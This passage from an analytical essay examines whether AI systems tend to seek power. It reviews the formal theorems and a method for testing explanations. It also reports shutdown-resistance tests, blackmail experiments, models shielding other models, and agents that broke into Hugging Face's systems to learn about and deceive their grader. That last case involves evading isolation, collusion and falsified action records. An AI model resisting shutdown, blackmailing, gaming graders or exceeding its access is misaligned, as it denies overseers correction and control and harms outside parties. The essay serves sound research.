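Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used swaps like this to prove much more general results. They worked with *Markov decision processes*, which are environments where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible, counting a reward one step later at γ times its value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. They defined the power that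 a state *s* gives the agent as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward in *s*, V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get from *s* onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

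Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, so the state's power is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, it will pick the better of the two. The average of the larger of two random numbers is 2/3, so a state with this choice gives the agent more power.

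An agent that has been switched off is usually in a dead end. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent aims to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, and could instead settle in either of two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding the dead end. In Pac-Man, for example, if we keep the rules of movement but replace the score with arbitrary rewards, most reward functions still favour not being killed by the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities.

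Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The results hold under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function.
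- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that a swap of states can match them up.
- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards.

The prediction also depends on the agent's patience. If γ is 0, the agent at the two doors cares only about the next state. A and the room are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent is no more likely to choose the open door than the other. Even for patient agents, the result about average reward covers where an agent ends up, but not every step on the way. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

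Real AI systems rarely follow the best possible policy, but this may not matter much. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power (2022)* extends the results to many ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. The system must have some setting that can be changed to redirect it from one outcome to another. A mediocre planner can meet this condition as easily as a perfect one. The condition on counting is harder to relax, because it takes the place of information about which aims real systems have.

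### Power as a choice of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on rewards or a particular kind of environment. His agent makes a series of choices that end in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. For example, an agent that can only toss a coin between A and B has one lottery, so it has less power than an agent that can also pick A, B or any mixture of the two.

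To represent ignorance about the agent's aims, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. He requires that the draw treat all outcomes alike, that it rule out no utility function in advance, and that it have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines three strengths of convergence. In a choice between more power and less, power is

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more,
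- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose more, and
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses more with probability 1.

Each must hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets his requirements. The kind of convergence he can prove depends on what "a wider range" means.

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
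| Lotteries that extend beyond all of the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and at least one more | Weak |
| Lotteries that extend beyond such a copy in every direction | Strict |

"In every direction" means that, for any lottery the weaker position offers, the stronger one lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can always do better in the stronger position, so it would accept some risk to get there. The proof doesn't establish how much risk, and some agents may accept very little.

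These results support several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option the dead agent has and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

But Tarsney points out that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure would always let us predict which of any two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

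His proof works for any case with three or more outcomes. For example, an agent facing four outcomes might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each. Outcomes the agent likes have a utility of 1, and those it dislikes have a utility of 0.

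| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and likes the other three | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome uses the veto to remove it. An agent that likes only one outcome takes the boost, because the veto would still leave it just a one-in-three chance of getting that outcome. A population made up almost entirely of the first kind, with each outcome equally likely to be the disliked one, meets Tarsney's requirements as long as every other utility function has some small chance of turning up. A random agent from this population will almost certainly choose the veto, while one from a similar population of the second kind will almost certainly choose the boost. So whichever option we say gives more power, the prediction that agents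 will choose it will be wrong for one of the populations.

Tarsney considers one natural measure, the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. In this example the veto and the boost both score about 0.65, so the measure would lead us to expect an even split in both populations, but within each population nearly every agent makes the same choice.

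The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both kinds of agent could then expect a utility close to 1. The one that likes a single outcome would much prefer this to the boost, and the one that dislikes a single outcome would lose almost nothing by giving up the veto. Tarsney therefore thinks that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to try. If many powerful agents shared the world and none could hope for anything like absolute power, he thinks convergence might be of little help in predicting what they would do. So the prediction depends heavily on how easily an AI system could overpower everyone else, and results about random preferences don't help answer that.

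Someone can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that each would accept whatever another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, the website agent and the operator can both hold the administrator's password without either losing power, as long as they want the same things and neither locks the other out. If they come to want different things and won't defer to each other, the agent can be sure of getting its way only if the operator can't stop it. We can't use a theorem about power to predict power over people without knowing whether such a conflict will arise.

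### From useful to pursued

Gallow separates the two parts of Bostrom's thesis and argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. Something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it, like the billion-dollar company in Carlsmith's example. An AI whose only aim was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by stopping to improve its own mind or collect resources, since that would delay the milk.

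Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources and technology at much lower cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. He is right about some costs, such as breaking a promise, which matters only to an agent that cares about promises. His answer seems less convincing for delay and the risk of failure, because these get in the way of most aims and a more capable agent would usually face less of both.

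Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. He calls one of her *n* options convergent if her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/*n*. He finds that she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

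A bias can be small. Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a single outcome for sure, and each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. Her desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The value of a coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad, and the sure outcome is slightly more likely to be the best option. She chooses it about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. If the only alternative were one of the coin tosses, there would be no bias.

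Gallow's result on survival appears to conflict with Tarsney's, partly because they differ on what the agent can have preferences about. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died. Gallow's agent, Sia, has desires about whole ways the world could be, and a world where she is alive and idle isn't the same as one where she is dead. She might prefer either, so staying alive doesn't give her everything that dying would. Tarsney's assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about, say, the number of paperclips in the world, but it fails for one that cares whether it exists.

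The bias towards keeping one's desires also has exceptions. Gallow describes an agent that faces two buttons and wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes it want only to push the other. The agent can't pursue its present aim without changing it, so it has no reason to keep its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

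### From pursued to catastrophic

An agent may pursue some power without pursuing much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that arguments for AI catastrophe often conflate.

| Claim | What we must add to the claim before it |
|---|---|
| Power would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals | |
| A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power | The gain is worth the cost, given everything else those agents care about |
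| They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Nothing else they care about, and no risk of failure, would stop them earlier |

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He does pursue some money, since he hopes his employer will pay him every month. To support the last claim, someone would have to show that AI agents lack scruples like his or would override them for a big enough gain.

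Thorstad accepts that power is often useful. Sharadin (2024) disputes how much even this supports the argument. He examines two accounts of what it means for something to promote a goal, and argues that accepting either one undermines the worrying conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

Defenders have replies at each step. *The Veto Variable (2026)* argues that a human's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is. An agent working on a cure for malaria and one making paperclips are both less likely to finish if someone can stop them halfway. Gallow's results don't refute this argument, because it starts from premises about agents that persist over time and not from a random draw of desires. But an agent whose aim is to do what its operator currently wants is no worse off when the operator stops it. *The Veto Variable* also concedes that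 a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

The strongest reply to Thorstad's demand for proof is that much less than proof is enough reason to worry. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough. Even a modest tendency to seek power matters if developers can't be confident before release that they have trained it out. This is a good reason for caution, but we still need an estimate of the chance that an agent would accept the sacrifices and risks of a serious bid for power. Tarsney leaves that calculation to future work because it depends on how we think the agent acquired its aims.

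Another defence appeals to mistakes in training, such as goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad agrees that these happen, but thinks the argument works only if they lead an AI to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or to care about something else so much that it outweighs everything people might lose. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous.

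Thorstad doubts that capable systems would make mistakes on that scale, because language models understand moral reasons well. Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that was asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, and it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without unnecessary harm. This shows the model could recognise the problem, but a system can explain why something is wrong and do it anyway. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Understanding moral reasons makes the crudest misreadings of an instruction less likely, but we need evidence from behaviour to know whether it restrains a system when ignoring those reasons would help it do its task.

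### Whether capable systems maximise expected utility

Tarsney and Gallow both assume an agent that maximises expected utility. The usual defence is that an agent that doesn't can be led into sure losses, like the woman who kept paying to swap drinks. Such *coherence arguments* assume that training, competition or the agent's own efforts to do better will remove the habits that cause these losses.

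Katja Grace, in her essay for AI Impacts, concludes from these arguments only that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She defines such behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She doesn't claim that every advanced system must already be consistent. A system could be subject to this force and still fall well short of maximising anything, just as competition between firms reduces waste without eliminating it.

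Tarsney himself is sceptical of coherence arguments, and refers to critical appraisals by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One weakness is that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking all its options. Suppose the website agent has no preference between host X, which is cheap, and host Y, which is fast. It doesn't value the two equally, because a small discount on X wouldn't make it prefer X. But it does prefer X to X with a worse contract. It might therefore swap X for Y, then swap Y for X with the worse contract, and end up with a worse deal than it started with.

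The agent could avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Its preferences would still have a gap, so no utility function could represent them, because a utility function gives every option a number and leaves no gaps. Another weakness is that training can only remove losses that occur in training. If nobody ever offers the agent that series of swaps, it loses nothing by being willing to accept them.

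These objections weaken the case for expecting power-seeking less than they may seem to. The extension of Turner and colleagues' results covers many agents that don't maximise expected utility, and an agent with a few gaps in its preferences can still want more servers. But this defence is incomplete. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't tell from consistency alone whether a system's preferences are about the world or about its own conduct, which greatly affects how useful power is to it.

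Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power even when power would bring better outcomes. If so, no kind of power can be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, since if we know nothing about an agent's aims, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is a fair way to represent complete ignorance, but we aren't completely ignorant about the systems AI companies build, because the companies are trying to train in the aversion and nobody there is trying to train in the attraction.

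### Whether real aims are like random draws

Thorstad shows how easily the result of counting can change. He replaces the single off state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless activity inside the computer, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. The same thing happens with the two doors if we divide A into ten slightly different outcomes. The first door then has ten of the twelve outcomes behind it, and 83% of random rankings favour it instead of 33%.

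A natural defence is that a sophisticated agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. A defender can still argue, more modestly, that a running agent can usually bring about more outcomes that differ in ways it cares about than one that is switched off. This is plausible for most aims concerning the world, but it requires assuming something about what the agent cares about, so it can't start from complete ignorance.

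Thorstad also questions whether rearranged values tell us anything about a real agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a cruel man, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most rearrangements favour a crime, but his upbringing is no more likely to have made him a criminal. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes the same complaint about assuming nothing about an AI system's designers, because we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make, not what would happen if they used no judgement.

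Turner and colleagues largely accept this point. They say their counting leaves out the fact that a designer usually tries to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow likewise grants the random draw only for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to suspect that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do that task than to have any of countless other desires.

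Asking which aims training would favour is a better starting point than treating the aim as a random draw. In a *behavioural selection model*, training strengthens whatever inside the system produced the rewarded behaviour. Training does not act on aims directly, so an aim gains influence only through the behaviour it leads to.

Suppose the website agent could have any of 100 aims, all equally likely before training. Ninety would lead it to resist a shutdown order, and ten to obey. The developer includes shutdown orders in training, which makes each of the ninety a thousand times less likely relative to the ten. The chance that the agent has one of the ninety falls from 90% to under 1% (0.09 out of 10.09). Once training can detect resistance, the fact that most of the possible aims lead to it makes almost no difference.

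But the ten remaining aims may not be equally safe. Five might lead the agent to obey the operator in every situation. The other five might lead it to obey only while someone is grading it, because it wants a good score or wants to keep its position until it has more freedom. All ten produce the same behaviour in training, so training can't favour the safe ones, and the chance that the agent has a safe aim stays at about 50%. With 50 unsafe aims of this kind and five safe ones, the chance would be about 9%. The counting argument regains some of its force here, because where training doesn't distinguish between aims, the result depends on which were more likely to begin with.

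We rarely know those starting chances. A network may learn simple aims more easily than complicated ones, and aims that resemble those described in its training text more easily than unfamiliar ones. Either tendency would make some aims more likely than we would estimate by counting all aims equally. The selection model therefore can't give us a reliable percentage for power-seeking, but developers can use it to improve training by adding situations in which the safe and unsafe aims lead to different behaviour.

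Selection also suggests which kinds of power a system might learn to seek. If extra permissions helped an agent finish its coding tasks in training, and nobody penalised it for taking them, we should expect it to take permissions in similar tasks later. We have much less reason to expect it to seek political influence, which would never have helped it in training, although a capable planner might work out that influence was useful. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of instrumental goal. Some become necessary given the end that people have imposed on a system, the time it has and the environment it works in. Others arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the setting combine in ways that the end didn't require.

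Researchers can check part of this by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR (2026)* treats convergence as holding only under certain conditions, and looks for it in saved versions of the language model OLMo-3. It studies training with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct. The models respond to six kinds of task based on the classic list of convergent goals. Another model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such goals, and the overall rate is the share of responses that score above 0.5. A rise in that rate from one saved version to the next would be evidence that the training between them encouraged such reasoning. But the scores cover only the models' written responses, not their actions.

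## Judging reported cases of power-seeking

People who think AI systems already seek power usually cite reports of what those systems have done. Suppose the furniture company's operator finds that his agent has copied the administrator's password and opened a second account for itself. The agent might have done this to gather power, but it might also have been following a recommendation in its notes to keep a spare login, or its own account might have lacked a permission it needed for a repair.

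He could judge the case in this order:

1. Find out exactly what the agent did, and in how many runs out of how many.
2. Read everything it had to go on, including its instructions, permissions and notes, and whatever it knew about how the developer would grade it.
3. List the explanations that fit. For each, write down a change of situation in which it predicts something different from the rest.
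4. Make those changes, or find someone who has.
5. Attribute no more than the results support, over the situations they cover.

Six explanations are worth checking in almost any case.

| Explanation | Change of situation | What the agent should do if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| It was told to | Remove the instruction, or say which instruction comes first | Stop opening accounts |
| It misread its permissions | Say plainly that it may not open accounts, and let it ask | Ask, or do without |
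| It needed the access for its task | Offer a permitted way to do the same repair | Use the permitted way, and give up the password |
| It was serving the scoring | Change what earns a good grade | Change its behaviour to match the new grading |
| It was playing a part | Keep the choice the same, but remove anything that suggests a story about a rogue machine | Behave like an ordinary technician |
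| It has a lasting aim for power | Offer access that is forbidden, ungraded and useless for the task, in many unrelated tasks | Take the access anyway, and keep it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent that takes a password because its repair requires one is still seeking power, as a means to the repair. But this explanation implies that the agent won't take passwords when its repairs don't require them.

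Changing one condition is rarely enough to show why an agent acted as it did. If the agent stops opening accounts once the operator forbids them, it may have misread its permissions earlier, or it may want more access but care more about obeying. The last row therefore combines several conditions. Even then, an agent that recognised the test might hold back.

### Lessons from the ape studies

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have often skipped steps like these when studying whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist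 Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it, and one famous "sentence" of 16 signs consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

The first criticism concerns anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Selective reporting makes anecdotes even weaker evidence. If one run in 500 goes wrong for no interesting reason, a tester who makes 1,000 runs should expect about two alarming transcripts, and people will read only those two.

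Many studies also lack a control condition. Researchers may tell a model to answer as many questions as possible at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavers between the two, then wavering over shutdown may show only how models handle contradictory instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, when they may just have been bad moves.

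The other two criticisms concern theory and language. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming, so a model that does what its instructions suggest can be counted as scheming. They also use words such as "pretending" that imply more than the results show. To pretend, a system would have to keep track of its real position while acting out another. We can attribute an aim to a system in the behavioural sense without claiming that it does this.

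Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. They consider the objection that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, and reply that the stakes shouldn't change how we assess the evidence. That is right, but the stakes can still affect what we should do. The operator could reasonably lock the second account on a 5% suspicion, but that suspicion wouldn't justify telling people that his agent was stealing.

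### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the fullest version of these tests, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

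The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interfered with its task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction.

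The low rates among weaker models don't necessarily show that they were more willing to shut down. The count includes only successful resistance, so a model that tried and failed to bypass the script would be counted the same as one that complied.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined the causes by changing the situation in a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. It used a stricter definition of compliance, under which the model had to go straight on to the command that would shut it down. The model failed to comply if it first tried to save its work or submit its answers early.

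| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Original test, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown and says to comply | 84% |
| The prompt says that shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

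The last two rows are the most useful for judging motive. If the model had avoided shutdown in order to survive, finishing the maths should have made no difference, and the prospect of being wiped should have made it resist harder. Instead, it resisted only when shutdown would interrupt its task and the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these last three situations, over 500 runs each.

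The improvement from 84% to 100% has two possible causes, and either or both may have contributed. The researchers told the model that shutdown had priority and also told it to keep using the command. They added the second instruction after noticing that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought that was how to accept shutdown. So in some of the 16% of cases that failed to comply under the strict definition, the model may have been trying to obey. Testing one instruction without the other would show how much each contributed.

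The model may also have been playing a part, or trying to solve what it took to be a puzzle. In the original test, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With an advance warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning. A model that takes its situation for a puzzle may treat the shutdown script as something it is supposed to get round.

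A perfect record over 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the model would never resist. If it resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000. At that rate, a million shutdowns would include about 3,000 cases of resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers say that resistance might return with more runs or a modified test. They also found that Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than their own, even in their version of the test. They conclude that the results are evidence that ambiguous instructions could cause accidents, but only weak evidence about a wish to survive, although a mild preference for survival remains possible.

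A commenter under their report objected that this misses what makes the tests worrying. He argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths has already followed the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions can suppress one result of that reasoning, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that the results support only a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which the model resists shutdown because it would stop this particular task, and don't show that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter answered that a model doesn't need a separate tendency, since it could apply the same reasoning to more and more tasks.

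Both seem partly right. The tests are good evidence of an instrumental aim to keep running while a task is unfinished and the instructions leave the task's priority unclear. The commenter's forecast requires that aim to persist in more situations, including ones where someone has clearly told the model to stop. In the clearest versions of the test, it didn't persist. Thorstad also accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks one kind of task with no serious harm at stake is poor evidence about systems whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

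### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment" put models in a more elaborate story. In the best-known version, a model working for a fictional company could infer from emails that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic found harmful behaviour of this general kind in 16 models from several companies. The main triggers were a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict involving its assigned goal. According to VentureBeat, leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of cases when they faced both.

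Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when an AI system independently chooses harmful actions to achieve a goal, whether to preserve itself or to do what it thinks it should. That definition works for counting harmful acts, but it combines two motives that would need different remedies. Varying the triggers one at a time can help a tester tell the motives apart.

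| Situation | It aims to serve its assigned goal | It aims to keep running | It is playing a scheming machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the opposite goal will replace it | Has a reason for blackmail | Has a reason for blackmail | Blackmails |
| A model with the same goal will replace it | Has little reason | Has a reason for blackmail | Blackmails |
| It will keep running, but with the opposite goal | Has a reason for blackmail | Has little reason | Blackmails if the story still suggests it |

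Testing the third explanation would require retelling the story without the drama. The model might learn that the supervisor had claimed the same expenses twice from a routine staff file containing dozens of other facts, and it might have several ordinary ways to object to the shutdown. A model following the conventions of a thriller should then behave differently, while one that strongly wanted to keep running should still look for something to use against the supervisor.

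Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges, in its published supplementary material, several features of the story that encouraged blackmail. For example, the story left the model no other way to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. A blackmail rate of 96% in such a story is little evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. It does show that safety training failed to stop these models when they had a motive and only one effective means.

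Rerunning the published blackmail scenario has become less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran it, along with a scenario about corporate espionage, to test whether a way of structuring models' reasoning would reduce harmful acts. The researchers recorded their prediction in advance, and also what they would conclude if the models did nothing harmful even without that structure. Every model clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off by the length limit, but in every case the models rejected blackmail in what they had written.

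These refusals also have more than one possible explanation. The newer models may be less willing to harm people for a goal, or they may have learned what to do in this famous story. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios, which would help distinguish these explanations. If models refused to blackmail the supervisor but sabotaged him in an unfamiliar story with the same incentives, we could learn little about their aims from the refusals.

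Self-preservation is a less natural explanation for a later group of experiments. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, perhaps even something like solidarity among AI systems. A tester could replace the threatened model with a human colleague about to lose his job, or with an ordinary database. A general aversion to harm should lead the model to protect the colleague too, whereas solidarity with AI systems should lead it to protect only the other model.

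### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had real victims, and nobody designed it to elicit bad behaviour. It began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

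Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

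Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into their targets. They didn't submit them because they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had got the string in the wrong way. In fact, OpenAI's scoring didn't include such a check, so they could have got a perfect score immediately. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, and entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the grader worked.

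Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, and used AI systems to classify the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
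| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues say the two reasons were often hard to distinguish.

The original instructions don't explain the intrusion, because they allowed agents to use only the specified weakness. But some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Misread permissions are an even weaker explanation, because in the transcripts examined for this question, agents often wrote that the intrusion was outside the task, and none concluded that it was allowed as part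 of the task. One agent overrode its own objection, writing "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI's description of the intrusion as a by-product of trying to solve the tests needs correcting, because many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. They were trying to pass a test they didn't expect to solve, so the intrusion is better explained as an attempt to get a passing score than as a way to get access they needed for the assigned task.

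Imitation of other agents may also have contributed. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, many without much deliberation about whether it would help them. Peer influence could also restrain them. One agent asked for the group's consent to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, then dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A tester could put new agents on a board where most messages objected to the intrusion. If the new agents usually stayed out of it, their conduct would depend heavily on the group they had joined.

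The evidence that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power is mixed. The most important coordinator of their earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When agents found no sign of a connection, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if access was only a means. But two-thirds of the 100 agents expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents also later gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and the investigators don't know whether or how they used it. These agents did seek power in the sense used here, at least as a means. It is much less clear that they would seek it in tasks where they had no grader to deceive.

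Some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. These risks are only limited evidence of a shared aim, because many of the volunteers already believed the grader would fail them and so had little to lose. Another agent dismantled its own experiment because the risk to its task was too high. The agents did respond to one another's failures, and when an experiment apparently ended one agent's run, others warned the group not to repeat it. A better test of a shared aim would be whether agents that still expected to pass made sacrifices for the group.

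Telling new agents that only the secret string counts would be a fairly direct way to distinguish the scoring explanation from a lasting aim for power. Agents that aimed to pass should submit the string and stop, while agents that wanted access for its own sake should carry on. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because they couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

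Wijk and colleagues base their conclusions largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what really produced an action. There is some reason to trust it here, since agents that worked hard to falsify the records of their actions showed little interest in altering their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, also did much of the analysis, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its account may be too charitable.

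They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. These questions matter here because OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If the same agents also took access they didn't need in unrelated training tasks, the explanation based on ExploitGym's scoring would be too narrow.

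### How far later work answers the critics

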